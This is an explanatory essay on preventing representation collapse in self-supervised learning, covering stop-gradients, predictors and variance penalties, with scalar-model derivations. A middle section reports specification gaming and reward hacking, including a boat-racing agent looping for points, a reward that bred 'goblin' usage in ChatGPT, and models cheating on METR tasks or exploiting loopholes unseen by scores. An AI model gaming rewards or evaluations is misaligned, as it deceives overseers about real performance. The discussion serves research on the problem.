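# Collapse prevention in self-supervised learning and what it suggests about specification gaming

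## Background: an objective that a constant output satisfies

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Uelwer, Robine and colleagues, 2023) describes it as two steps, inventing a target for each input and then applying ordinary supervised learning to the resulting pairs. For example, a language model can learn to fill in a blanked-out word, with the missing word serving as the label. People usually care less about the answers to the invented task than about the encoder, the part of the network that turns an input into a list of numbers called its representation. A good representation of a photograph keeps what later tasks need, such as which animal is in it, and drops the rest, such as the lighting.

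Labels cost money, and a good encoder makes it possible to train a classifier with far fewer of them. In *VICReg*, Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021) trained a standard image network without labels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and then fine-tuned it on 1 percent of the labels. It classified 54.8 percent of test photographs correctly, compared with 25.4 percent for the same network trained only on that 1 percent.

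Predicting missing parts of an input suits text better than images. A network can score every word in a vocabulary, but nobody can list every patch of pixels that might fill a hole in a picture, as Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021) points out. Joint-embedding methods avoid the problem by never predicting pixels. They make two altered versions of an input, called views, that keep its content, and train the encoder to give both the same representation. For images, the views are typically random crops with distorted colours, sometimes flipped or blurred. The choice of alterations determines what counts as content. Uelwer and colleagues note that a car flipped left to right is still a car, whereas a vertical flip may put the sky at the bottom.

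Written out, with f for the encoder, x₁ and x₂ for the two views, and E for the average over inputs and views, the joint-embedding loss is

L(f) = ½ E‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²

The factor of ½ only simplifies later formulas. The idea goes back to the early 1990s but drew little attention until a revival began in late 2019.

This loss is a squared distance, so it cannot be lower than zero. An encoder that outputs the same vector for every input has a loss of exactly zero, because the two representations being compared always match. Such an encoder is therefore a global minimum, even though its representations carry no information about the input, a failure called complete collapse.

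The constant encoder beats a useful encoder on the stated objective. A useful encoder would also score zero if it could identify the dog's breed from any crop, but real crops lose information. One crop may show the dog's head and another mostly grass, so an encoder that registers the dog will sometimes produce different outputs for the two, which raises its loss. The constant encoder's loss is always zero, and more data or a better optimizer will not remove its advantage.

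A constant output cannot satisfy an objective that requires reconstructing the input, because the target pixels are fixed before training begins and differ from image to image. In the joint-embedding loss, the network being trained produces both sides of the comparison, so training can change the target as well as the prediction. Reconstruction methods have other shortcuts. Uelwer and colleagues mention that a network can fill in a hidden patch by extending the neighbouring pixels, which is why such methods hide as much as 75 percent of the image.

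Collapse also happens in practice. In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, Chen and He (2020) removed one protective operation from a working method and changed nothing else. Their loss was the negative cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors and has a minimum of −1. The optimizer quickly reached −1 with identical outputs for all images. A classifier trained on those representations was right 0.1 percent of the time, which is chance for 1,000 classes, compared with 67.7 percent when the operation was in place. Because cosine similarity ignores length, shrinking the outputs would not have lowered the loss, and the network instead collapsed by giving them all the same direction.

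The most direct way to prevent collapse is to also show the network pairs of different inputs and add a loss that pushes their representations apart. Contrastive methods do this, so a constant output scores badly, but they need many of these negative pairs. SimCLR, a well-known contrastive method, works best with batches of around 4,096 images, and other methods store a queue of past examples. Meta AI's *Understanding and mitigating dimensional collapse in contrastive learning methods* (2022) reports that contrastive training can still leave representations varying in only some of their available dimensions, a failure known as dimensional collapse. Non-contrastive methods such as BYOL, SimSiam and VICReg don't use negative pairs. This makes them less resource-intensive but also more puzzling, because matched pairs alone contain no information that cats and otters differ.

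### The scalar model

A model with a single trainable number shows the mechanism. Let each input be one number, and let its two views x₁ and x₂ have mean zero, variance 1 and correlation c = 0.9. The encoder multiplies by a weight: z = wx. The loss becomes

½ E(wx₁ − wx₂)² = ½w²(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9) = 0.1w²

Gradient descent moves w against the slope of this curve, which is 0.2w, so dw/dt = −0.2w and w decays exponentially to zero. Starting from w = 1, it halves about every 3.5 units of time. At time 10, the weight is down to 0.14 and the loss has fallen from 0.1 to less than 0.002. The correlation between the two representations stays at 0.9 throughout, because multiplying both views by the same number cannot change it. The encoder has shrunk its outputs without getting better at matching them, but the run would look successful to anyone watching only the loss.

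Each view is the sum of a shared part with variance 0.9 and a private part with variance 0.1. Subtracting one representation from the other cancels the shared part and leaves the private noise, multiplied by w. The loss therefore penalizes passing on noise but does not reward passing on the signal, so it is minimized at w = 0, where the representation passes on nothing. Making the views identical would not help, because with c = 1 the loss is zero for every w and training has nothing to learn from.

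Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) proved the multidimensional version in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*. In a linear network whose two branches share weights, with gradients flowing through both, the weights go to zero whenever a certain matrix stays bounded away from zero. This condition holds if the views differ in every direction. With the scalar values, their equation reduces to dw/dt = −0.2w.

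The model z = wx can collapse only to zero, whereas a real encoder can collapse to any constant. It also cannot show dimensional collapse, because it has a single output. But we can add remedies to it one at a time and work out by hand how each affects w.

### Specification gaming

Outside representation learning, the usual name for this sort of failure is specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". When the objective is a reward, as in reinforcement learning, people mostly call it reward hacking. Formal definitions compare performance on the training reward with performance on the true objective. The training reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives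 the everyday examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests as a proxy for working code.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the classic case of specification gaming. An agent was trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

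OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited, the reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. The personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its uses of "goblin". The habit also spread to answers given without the Nerdy instructions, which OpenAI attributes partly to a feedback loop in which the model's own outputs, including some with "goblin" in them, went into the data for later training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already listed this kind of loop among the sources of reward hacking, describing an objective with a component that reinforces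 itself until it outweighs what the designer intended.

Collapse fits the definition of specification gaming well. The stated objective is that two representations match, and the intended outcome is an encoder that separates cats from otters. A constant output makes the representations match without separating anything. As in the goblin example, but not the boat example, part of the training target came from the system being trained.

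### A tame failure and its remedies

As specification gaming goes, though, collapse is remarkably tame. Anyone can write down the constant solution before training starts, whereas the boat's trainers learned of the lagoon from the boat. Spotting collapse takes one line of code: compute how much each output varies over a batch of inputs. Chen and He saw this spread drop to zero in the collapsed run, while in the healthy run it stayed near 1/√d for d output dimensions, about 0.022 for their 2,048. They needed no labels for it. (Accuracy is a worse test, as they note, because a run that diverges can also end up at chance.)

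The goblins lowered no evaluation score. OpenAI first measured them in November and found the cause only after another model release, by which time GPT-5.5 was already in training. Outright cheating can be even harder to handle because it corrupts the measurement itself. The evaluator METR (2026) estimated the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes, and METR trusted neither figure. In controlled experiments, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that language models learned to exploit loopholes while their ordinary performance scores sometimes held steady or improved, in which case monitoring those scores would not reveal the exploitation.

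Practitioners also routinely avoid collapse, with some exceptions. *GURU* (2026), which describes a system for automating engineering and operations work, reports collapse in runs whose only protection was a slowly updated copy of the network. An explicit constraint on the distribution of representations generally prevented it, but the paper's best model on downstream tasks still relied on the slowly updated copy alone. Reward hacking is much less well controlled, and Rogero finds no remedy yet that holds up as models become more capable.

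Collapse is a relatively easy failure to address because engineers already know the bad solution and can forbid it. In harder cases they don't know the bad solution, so remedies that work by specifying what to avoid may teach little about them. This limitation applies less to remedies that change how training proceeds or what supplies the target, because they don't specify the bad solution. The remedies for collapse include all of these, so it helps to sort them by what they change.

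Some methods change which solutions are optimal. VICReg adds a penalty whenever the standard deviation of an output dimension over a batch falls below a threshold, set to 1. In the scalar model, that standard deviation is the size of w, so the penalty is largest at w = 0 and disappears at w = 1. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) expresses the same idea as a hard constraint on the representations, which in one dimension amounts to w² = 1. Negative pairs also change which solutions are optimal. With any of these methods, and enough weight on the penalty, a constant output is no longer a good solution to the stated problem.

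Other methods leave the collapsed solution optimal but change the path that training takes. Chen and He's SimSiam adds a small network, the predictor, to one branch and a stop-gradient to the other, so each update treats the second branch's representation as fixed. A constant output still attains the minimum loss of −1, but training that starts elsewhere doesn't converge to it. Since the training procedure prevents collapse and the loss does not, another way of minimizing the same loss could return a constant encoder.

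Changing the source of the target can also prevent collapse. Suppose that in the scalar model the target is x₂ itself, supplied by a frozen teacher whose weight stays at 1. The loss is then ½ E(wx₁ − x₂)², which has a minimum of 0.095 at w = 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the constant encoder. Collapse no longer minimizes the loss, even without an added constraint, because the learner can't change the target. However, the learner's representations are now only as good as the teacher's. A momentum target is a compromise in which the teacher is a copy of the learner whose weights slowly follow the learner's, so the learner influences its own target after a delay. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) notes that standard versions of these architectures, which predict the representation of a hidden part of an input from a visible part, rely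 on such copies, and that the copies give no explicit control over how the representations are distributed.

Working systems rarely rely on just one kind of safeguard against collapse. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) lists momentum targets, variance and covariance penalties, frozen teachers and distributional constraints as current practice for predictive architectures. When a method combines several devices, it is hard to tell which ones prevent collapse. *ViTAMINS* (2026) attributes the stability of I-JEPA, an influential image model, mainly to its masked prediction task and asymmetric architecture, while the stochastic-architecture paper points to the model's momentum target. To settle such disagreements, researchers have to run ablations, in which they remove one component, retrain, and check whether the outputs become constant.

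## Stop-gradient: treating the target as a constant

The operation that Chen and He removed from their method is the stop-gradient. In each training step, a forward pass runs the inputs through the network and computes the loss, and a backward pass computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. A stop-gradient doesn't change the forward pass, but it blocks derivatives on the backward pass. In an example from the documentation of JAX, a software library that computes derivatives automatically, the derivative of x² at x = 3 is 6. With x wrapped in a stop-gradient, the function still returns 9, but its derivative is 0 because x is treated as a constant.

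In a joint-embedding loss, the stop-gradient goes around the target. With sg for the operation and h for the predictor on the other branch, the loss for one pair of views is

½‖h(f(x₁)) − sg(f(x₂))‖²

Adding sg doesn't change the value of this loss. Changing a weight of f can lower the loss by moving the prediction towards the target or by moving the target towards the prediction. With sg, the backward pass includes only the effect of moving the prediction.

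The target is constant only within a single step. After the weights change, the next forward pass computes a new target from them, as *Dual RL* (2023) points out for the same technique in reinforcement learning. Unlike a learner with a frozen teacher, the network still determines its own target, but the update leaves out that influence.

Reinforcement learning has long relied on stop-gradient. Temporal-difference learning trains a network to estimate how much reward will follow from a given state, and the target is the reward just received plus the network's own estimate for the next state. JAX's *Higher-order derivatives* uses this method to show why a programmer might block a gradient. With the target treated as a constant, the update is usually called a semi-gradient. Training settles where the semi-gradient is zero, as *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (2026) notes,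 and the loss may not be lowest there.

### The scalar model with a fixed target

Suppose the predictor in the scalar model multiplies the first representation by a number p. The loss is then

½ E(pwx₁ − wx₂)² = ½w²(p² + 1 − 1.8p)

For p = 0.9 this equals 0.095w², which has slope 0.19w. Ordinary gradient descent therefore gives dw/dt = −0.19w, and the encoder collapses almost as fast as it did without a predictor.

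The prediction branch contributes p(p − 0.9)w to the slope, and the target branch contributes (1 − 0.9p)w. For p = 0.9 these come to 0 and 0.19w, so all of the pressure towards collapse comes through the target. A stop-gradient removes the target's contribution and leaves dw/dt = 0. The weight stays at its initial value, even though shrinking it would lower the loss.

Without a predictor (p = 1), each branch contributes 0.1w to the gradient. A stop-gradient removes one of the two contributions, so the weight still decays to zero, but at a rate of 0.1w instead of 0.2w, halving about every 7 units of time instead of every 3.5. Tian and colleagues prove that the weights of linear networks with many dimensions also go to zero, with or without a stop-gradient, if there is no predictor and the views differ in every direction. Chen and He make a similar observation about SimSiam, in which each view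 serves as the target for the other. Without the predictor, a stop-gradient halves the gradient but doesn't change its direction, and SimSiam collapsed when they trained it without the predictor.

A smaller predictor has the opposite effect. With p fixed at 0.5, the stop-gradient update is dw/dt = +0.2w. The weight doubles every 3.5 units of time and the loss quadruples, so training is not descending the loss. *Drive vs. Decay* derives a ratio that separates these cases. The collapsed state repels nearby weights when the ratio is above 1 and attracts them when it is below 1. In the scalar model the ratio is 0.9/p, so the boundary is at p = 0.9. In every case w = 0 remains an equilibrium, so an encoder that starts there stays there.

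With only one weight, it is always possible to invent some other function whose slope matches the update. Without a predictor, for instance, the update −0.1w descends the function 0.05w². This stops working once training changes p as well as w. The updates are then

dw/dt = p(0.9 − p)w and dp/dt = (0.9 − p)w²

If both updates came from the slope of a single function, the derivative of the first with respect to p would equal the derivative of the second with respect to w. These derivatives are (0.9 − 2p)w and 2(0.9 − p)w, which differ by 0.9w. So no function of w and p has these updates as its downhill direction.

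Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) conjectured in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, which introduced BYOL, that the method does not descend a single loss. They compared it to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images, another tries to detect them, and no single loss is minimized by both. If so, they argued, there is no prior reason to expect BYOL to end up at a minimum such as the constant encoder.

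Gradient descent with small enough steps keeps lowering its loss, but semi-gradients come with no such guarantee. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) notes that in reinforcement learning they can diverge or oscillate even without sampling noise. Giving up the guarantee of descent is attractive in joint-embedding training only because collapsed representations minimize the loss.

### SimSiam's ablation

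Chen and He trained SimSiam on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the data), with ResNet-50, a standard image network, as the main part of the encoder. When they removed only the stop-gradient, the outputs became constant, the loss reached its minimum of −1, and accuracy fell from 67.7 to 0.1 percent.

The collapsed run still had its predictor and batch normalization, so neither was enough to prevent collapse. Batch normalization rescales activations using statistics from the current batch, and some researchers had suspected that it prevented collapse in BYOL. Removing it from the projection and prediction layers while keeping the stop-gradient cut accuracy to 34.6 percent but did not cause collapse. Training also worked with batches of only 64 images (66.1 percent), with a different similarity measure, and with a loss that used only one of the two views as a target.

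*Connecting Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture with Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2024) reaches a matching theoretical result for I-JEPA. In a linear version of the model without the stop-gradient, the representations decay exponentially to zero.

Chen and He suggest that SimSiam implicitly solves a problem with two sets of unknowns, the encoder's weights and a separate target vector for each image. They treat each target as a free variable rather than the output of a network. Such a problem can be solved by alternating between fitting the encoder with the targets fixed and, with the encoder fixed, setting each image's target to its average representation over all views. The clustering algorithm k-means similarly alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving the cluster centres. On this reading, SimSiam takes a single gradient step on the encoder and then refreshes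 the targets using one random view. The stop-gradient follows because the targets are constants while the encoder is being fitted.

"Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning" tested the idea by storing the targets and taking many encoder steps before refreshing them. Every version worked, including one that refreshed only once per epoch, and refreshing every 10 or 100 steps gave better results than SimSiam.

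These experiments support alternation as a description of the algorithm. But the constant solution is also optimal for the two-part problem, and Chen and He acknowledge that their hypothesis "does not explain why collapsing is prevented". They tentatively suggest that a randomly initialized network is unlikely to produce constant targets, and that the method never computes a gradient that would move all the targets together.

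The scalar model is a reason to doubt that alternation is enough to prevent collapse. If the targets are computed with the current weight w and there is no predictor, the best-fitting new weight is 0.9w, because the best linear guess at one view is 0.9 times the other. Each round therefore multiplies the weight by 0.9, and after ten rounds about 35 percent of it is left.

The position of the stop-gradient also matters. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, moved it to the predictor's input, so the encoder learned only by moving the target towards the prediction. The outputs collapsed and accuracy fell from 66.6 percent to 1 percent. The scalar model also predicts this collapse. With p = 0.9, keeping only the target's contribution gives dw/dt = −0.19w, the same as the full gradient.

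Zhang and colleagues also dispute Chen and He's claim that the predictor substitutes for averaging over views. Chen and He had reached 55.0 percent without a predictor by keeping a running average of each image's past representations. But training still collapsed when Zhang and colleagues averaged 10 or 25 fresh views from the current network. Perhaps the running average helped because its targets were older, rather than because it averaged over views.

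In *The Common Stability Mechanism Behind Most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches*, Jha, Blaschko and colleagues (2024) propose another explanation, that successful methods all keep the average representation over the whole dataset close to zero. Researchers agree much more on the result of the ablation than on its cause.

### Collapse after early success

SimSiam collapsed almost immediately without its stop-gradient, but collapse can also happen late in training. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) studied classifiers in which each class label has a trainable vector, and training pulls images and their label vectors together. Placing every image and every label at the same point gives a loss of zero, which would not be possible if the labels were fixed as usual.

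They trained such classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). On both, training accuracy rose quickly and then declined while the loss kept falling. This is unusual, since longer training normally improves accuracy on the training set even when it reduces accuracy on other data. They also tracked the smallest distance between any two label vectors. At first the loss fell much faster than this distance. Later the two fell in parallel, which indicates that the loss was then falling mainly because the labels were moving closer together.

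The minimal model has no network, and training adjusts each sample's representation directly. If each sample belongs to one class, the representations converge to their label vectors and the classes stay separate. The constant solution also has zero loss, but nothing pushes training towards it once the fit is perfect.

Now suppose that a fraction r of the samples cannot be fitted consistently, perhaps because of wrong labels or a network that is too limited. Yao and colleagues call these samples frustrated, and represent them as samples attached to every class at once. They come to rest at the average of all the label vectors, written v̄. Each label vector v comes to rest at the average of its own samples, so

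v = (1 − r)v + r v̄

For any r above zero, the only solution is v = v̄ for every class, which is complete collapse. Collapse is slow when r is small, because ordinary samples approach their labels at some rate γ, whereas the labels approach each other at about rγ. With 5 percent of samples frustrated, collapse is about 20 times slower than learning, which would explain why accuracy rises before it falls. The private noise in the scalar model plays a similar role, since shrinking lowers the loss because the encoder can't match that part of the data.

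Yao and colleagues then added a linear layer W, applied to samples and labels alike, and a stop-gradient on whichever of the two was serving as the target. Consider one dimension in which the label vectors average to zero, so that the frustrated samples rest at zero. For an ordinary sample u and its label v, the conditions for rest are

Wu = v and Wv = (1 − r)u

Combining them gives W² = 1 − r. With r = 0.05, training can come to rest at W ≈ 0.975 with the classes still separated. Without the stop-gradient, the corresponding conditions combine to

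(W² + 1)² = 4W²(1 − r)

This has no solution for r above zero, because (W² + 1)² is always at least 4W². The only remaining resting point is u = v = 0.

The stop-gradient does not change the loss landscape. At the points where training stops with the labels still separated, the loss is above zero, and moving the labels together would reduce it. Training stops there because the remaining gradient comes through the targets, and the stop-gradient excludes it from the update.

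Simulations of the minimal model supported this. Without a stop-gradient, the distances between labels fell towards zero in every setting tested, and with one they typically levelled off. On MNIST the stop-gradient kept accuracy high and the labels apart, but the final loss was higher. That comparison is a single run of 200 epochs on an easy dataset. According to the paper, the randomness of ordinary training can still occasionally push a run into collapse, especially a very long one, and this is more of a concern for large models because they are expensive to retrain.

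### Changing the path without changing the optimum

*Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (Hong, 2026) shows the practical consequences of the constant solution remaining optimal. Hong trained small networks to predict the representation of an image's next patch, using a cosine loss like SimSiam's.

On MNIST, the run with a stop-gradient finished at a loss of −0.926, and a linear classifier on its best layer was 87.3 percent accurate. The run without one reached the minimum loss of −1.000, but its accuracy was only 60.0 percent. Its effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions the representations use, was 4.0, compared with 17.1 with the stop-gradient. On CIFAR-10, removing the stop-gradient lowered the effective rank from 21.0 to 2.1, but accuracy stayed at about 32 percent, no better than a linear classifier on the raw pixels. These were short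 runs with one random seed each, so the exact figures matter less than the ordering. On both datasets, choosing the run with the lower loss would mean choosing the collapsed one.

A large enough variance penalty would correct that ranking. With a stop-gradient, the constant encoder still has the lowest possible loss, but training doesn't reach it. This protection therefore works only if no other part of the process, such as automated tuning or selection among finished runs, searches for the lowest loss.

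## The predictor: why an asymmetric extra network matters

In SimSiam, both views pass through the same encoder, but only one view's output then goes through the predictor. The predictor is a two-layer network with 2,048 inputs, 512 hidden units and 2,048 outputs. It learns to turn that view's representation into the other's, which is the target behind the stop-gradient. Later tasks use the encoder's representations without the predictor.

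Training fails without the predictor. When Chen and He removed it and kept the stop-gradient, the outputs collapsed and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.7 to 0.1 percent. Freezing the predictor at its random initial values gave 1.5 percent, but this was a different failure, in which the loss stayed high and training never converged. Accuracy rose slightly, to 68.1 percent, when the predictor kept its full learning rate while the encoder's decayed on schedule. Chen and He suggest that the predictor has to adapt to the latest representations, so it should not settle before they do.

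A fixed predictor is a problem in the scalar model too, because the encoder's weight stays constant only when p = 0.9, and a randomly initialized p will almost never equal exactly that value.

A predictor does not improve every method. Chen and He added a predictor and a stop-gradient to SimCLR, which already uses negative pairs to prevent collapse, and neither addition helped.

### What an optimal predictor guarantees

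*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proved that a predictor can rule out one form of collapse if it is always optimal for the current encoder. In the paper's setting, an agent moves between states, and a network learns to predict the next state's representation from the current state's. The two states serve as the two views, and a constant representation again has zero loss.

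The model has a finite number of states. The encoder is a table Φ with one row per state and k columns. Each row is a state's representation, and each column lists the values of one output dimension across all states. The predictor is a k × k matrix P, so the table of predictions is ΦP. The target also comes from Φ, but with a stop-gradient applied.

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the predictions. For a squared loss, G consists of the average prediction errors, weighted by how often each state occurs. Changing P changes the predictions through Φ, so the chain rule gives ΦᵀG as the gradient with respect to P, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Since P is optimal, this gradient is zero:

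ΦᵀG = 0

The same thing happens in linear regression, where the errors of the best fit are uncorrelated with the inputs. Changing Φ changes the predictions through P, and the stop-gradient excludes the effect on the target. Gradient descent therefore moves the encoder by

dΦ/dt = −GPᵀ

Multiplying on the left by Φᵀ gives

Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) = −(ΦᵀG)Pᵀ = 0

The encoder's update is thus orthogonal to all of its current columns. By the product rule, the inner products of the columns change at the rate

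d(ΦᵀΦ)/dt = Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) + (dΦ/dt)ᵀΦ = 0

The matrix ΦᵀΦ determines the length of every column of Φ and the angle between every pair. Since it never changes, the columns can rotate together, but they cannot shrink to zero, and columns that start in different directions cannot line up.

The proof needs both conditions. If P is not optimal, ΦᵀG is not zero. Without the stop-gradient, the encoder's update gains a term from the target, which need not be orthogonal to the columns. Tang and colleagues tested this in 100 randomly generated 20-state environments, starting with two orthogonal columns. When both conditions held, the columns stayed close to orthogonal. They began to line up when the researchers let gradients flow into the target or added random noise to the optimal predictor. More noise made the alignment worse, as did a larger learning rate, which departs further from the proof's assumption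 of infinitely small steps.

However, the theorem does not rule out every collapse, because ΦᵀΦ measures each column without subtracting its average. A column with the same value for every state can therefore keep its length while carrying no information. One environment in the paper's appendix has two states, and the agent stays in its current state 90 percent of the time. If the representation has only one column, training under the theorem's conditions moves it, from almost any start, towards equal values for both states. This is complete collapse, even though ΦᵀΦ never changes. With more columns, at most one dimension can disappear this way, because all constant columns are parallel. The theorem therefore mainly protects against dimensional collapse.

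Within these limits, rotation can still produce useful representations. Tang and colleagues prove that rotation never reduces a measure of how much the columns capture about the transitions, provided that transitions are symmetric, all states are equally likely, and the columns start orthogonal with length 1. However, the measure may not reach its maximum. In another two-state environment, where the agent switches state 90 percent of the time, some starting points lead to a representation whose optimal predictor is zero, and training stops there.

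### The scalar model with both parts learning

In practice the predictor learns by gradient descent alongside the encoder, so it isn't always optimal. Recall the scalar model's updates with a stop-gradient:

dw/dt = p(0.9 − p)w and dp/dt = (0.9 − p)w²

Multiplying the first equation by w and the second by p makes their right-hand sides equal. This means w² and p² always change at the same rate, so

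w² − p² = constant

Tian and colleagues proved the matrix version of this result. Since the starting values fix the constant, they also limit where training can end.

Suppose w = 0.5 and p = 0.1 at the start, so the constant is 0.24. The predictor rises towards 0.9, where both updates stop. At that point, w² = 0.81 + 0.24 = 1.05, so w is about 1.02, roughly twice its initial value.

If we now start with w = 0.3 and p = 1, the constant is −0.91. Since p is above 0.9, both numbers fall. But p can't reach 0.9, because w² would then have to be negative (0.81 − 0.91 = −0.10). Instead, w goes to zero while p approaches 0.95. The table adds an intermediate case.

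| Start | w² − p² | End | Loss at start | Loss at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5, p = 0.1 | 0.24 | w = 1.02, p = 0.90 | 0.104 | 0.100 |
| w = 0.5, p = 1 | −0.75 | w = 0.24, p = 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| w = 0.3, p = 1 | −0.91 | w = 0, p = 0.95 | 0.009 | 0 |

All three runs use the same loss function and update rule and differ only in their starting values. The run with the largest final weight also has the highest final loss. Its loss first falls to about 0.084 and then climbs back to 0.100 as the encoder grows.

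A faster predictor makes collapse less likely. If the predictor learns α times as fast as the encoder, the conserved quantity becomes w² − p²/α. With α = 10, the run that started at w = 0.3 and p = 1 ends at w = 0.27 instead of collapsing. Tian and colleagues show that the encoder avoids collapse if w² starts above p²/α. This condition is easier to meet when α is large.

But a faster predictor also limits how much the encoder's weight can grow. With α = 10, the run that started at w = 0.5 and p = 0.1 ends at w = 0.57 instead of 1.02. An infinitely fast predictor would always be at 0.9, and the encoder's weight would never move. This is the one-dimensional case of Tang and colleagues' theorem, in which the same conservation law stops the encoder from both shrinking and growing.

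Tian and colleagues found a similar problem on STL-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They trained BYOL for 100 epochs with a linear predictor, recomputing an estimate of the optimal predictor at every step. Accuracy was 40.7 percent, compared with 74 to 75 percent when they trained the predictor by gradient descent. An optimal predictor may therefore help prevent collapse without producing good representations.

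Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, reduces the influence of the starting values by making the difference between w² and p²/α fade exponentially. In Tian and colleagues' experiments on STL-10, BYOL with a linear predictor reached 74.5 percent with weight decay and 70.6 percent without it.

Too much weight decay causes collapse by itself. Suppose α = 1 and the encoder and predictor start with equal weights. They then stay equal, and with weight decay at rate η the scalar equations reduce to

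dw/dt = w²(0.9 − w) − ηw

For η = 0.1, the weight settles at 0.77 if it starts above 0.13 and goes to zero if it starts below. For η above about 0.2, it goes to zero wherever it starts.

### Alignment and DirectPred

A real encoder has hundreds of outputs, and the predictor can mix them. Let F be the average of zzᵀ over all inputs, where z is the representation. The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue s is the mean squared output along one of them. If the outputs have zero mean, their components along different eigenvectors are uncorrelated. Tian and colleagues prove that the predictor's eigenvectors gradually align with those of F. Their proof assumes a linear network, a symmetric predictor and inputs that vary equally in every direction, and it requires a certain matrix to stay positive definite.

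After alignment, each direction independently follows the scalar equations, with s replacing w² and an eigenvalue of the predictor replacing p. Tian and colleagues also observed the alignment when they trained BYOL with ResNet-18, a nonlinear image network, on STL-10.

Since a trained predictor ends up with the eigenvectors of F anyway, a method called DirectPred computes the predictor directly instead of training it by gradient descent. It estimates F from recent batches, gives the predictor the same eigenvectors, and sets each of the predictor's eigenvalues to √s plus a small constant. On ImageNet, DirectPred reached 72.4 percent accuracy after 300 epochs, compared with 72.5 percent for BYOL's usual trained two-layer predictor and 69.9 percent for a trained linear one. After 60 epochs, the figures were 64.4, 64.7 and 59.4 percent.

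Without the small constant, DirectPred sets p = w in the scalar model (for positive w), so

dw/dt = w²(0.9 − w)

Every positive starting weight now leads to 0.9, including w = 0.3, which collapsed when p started at 1. The square-root rule keeps the predictor small while the encoder is small, so the encoder can grow. The optimal predictor is 0.9 whatever the encoder's size, and it leaves the weight where it started.

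Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke (2022), in *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL*, interpret these dynamics as a hidden control on variance. They analyse predictors of the DirectPred type, whose eigenvalue λ in each direction increases with the variance of the representations in that direction. For a squared-distance loss in a linear network, averaging over views gives

dz/dt ∝ λ(1 − λ)z

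The outputs grow in directions where λ is below 1 and shrink where it is above 1, so every direction tends towards the same variance. VICReg's explicit penalty, by contrast, only sets a lower limit on variance.

With a cosine loss, which most practical systems use, the directions influence one another and λ has no fixed target, so training settles when all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal. With either loss, directions with small λ learn slowly. Halvagal and colleagues propose modified losses that make all directions learn at the same speed, and report faster early learning.

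Their equations are less successful at explaining why training fails without a predictor. Averaging over views removes the private noise that lets shrinking reduce the loss, so the squared-loss equations predict that representations will not change without a predictor. In the scalar model and in Tian and colleagues' analysis, they decay to zero. For the cosine loss, the equations predict that learning will be extremely slow but that representations will not collapse, yet SimSiam collapsed when Chen and He removed its predictor.

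### Drive and decay

*Drive vs. Decay*, published in October 2026, gives a theory of how joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) behave very close to collapse. A JEPA predicts the representation of a target view from that of a partly masked context view. The theory addresses whether an encoder whose weights are almost zero will move away from zero or return to it.

In the scalar model with a stop-gradient, the encoder's update has two parts:

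dw/dt = 0.9pw − p²w

The first is the drive, which comes from the correlation between the views and makes the weight grow. The second is the decay, which comes from the size of the prediction itself and makes the weight shrink. Their ratio, which has to exceed 1 for small weights to grow, is

μ = 0.9p / p² = 0.9/p

The decay depends on the square of the predictor, whereas the drive is only proportional to it, so doubling the predictor's weights halves μ.

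In higher dimensions, each pair of a data direction and a predictor direction has its own μ, which under the paper's assumptions is the product of a data factor and a predictor factor. The data factor reflects how much of the target the context view retains, and very heavy masking tends to lower it. A momentum target affects how quickly the encoder escapes, but generally not whether it does.

For example, suppose the correlation between views is 0.9 in two directions of the data, and a fixed symmetric predictor has eigenvalues 0.5 and 1.2. The ratios μ are then 1.8 and 0.75. The representations grow along the predictor's first direction and shrink along its second, leaving a single dimension, which is dimensional collapse. In general, the number of directions with μ above 1 is a "rank budget", an upper limit on how many dimensions can grow out of the collapsed state.

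The theory can treat the predictor as fixed because it hardly changes near collapse. For w = 0.01 and p = 0.5, the encoder grows at 20 percent per unit of time, while p rises at a rate of only 0.00004. This approximation fails when w is further from zero. The run that started at w = 0.5 and p = 1 had an initial μ of 0.9 but did not collapse, because the predictor had time to fall to 0.9. So μ indicates whether the collapsed state attracts nearby encoders, but an encoder that starts further away may never reach that state.

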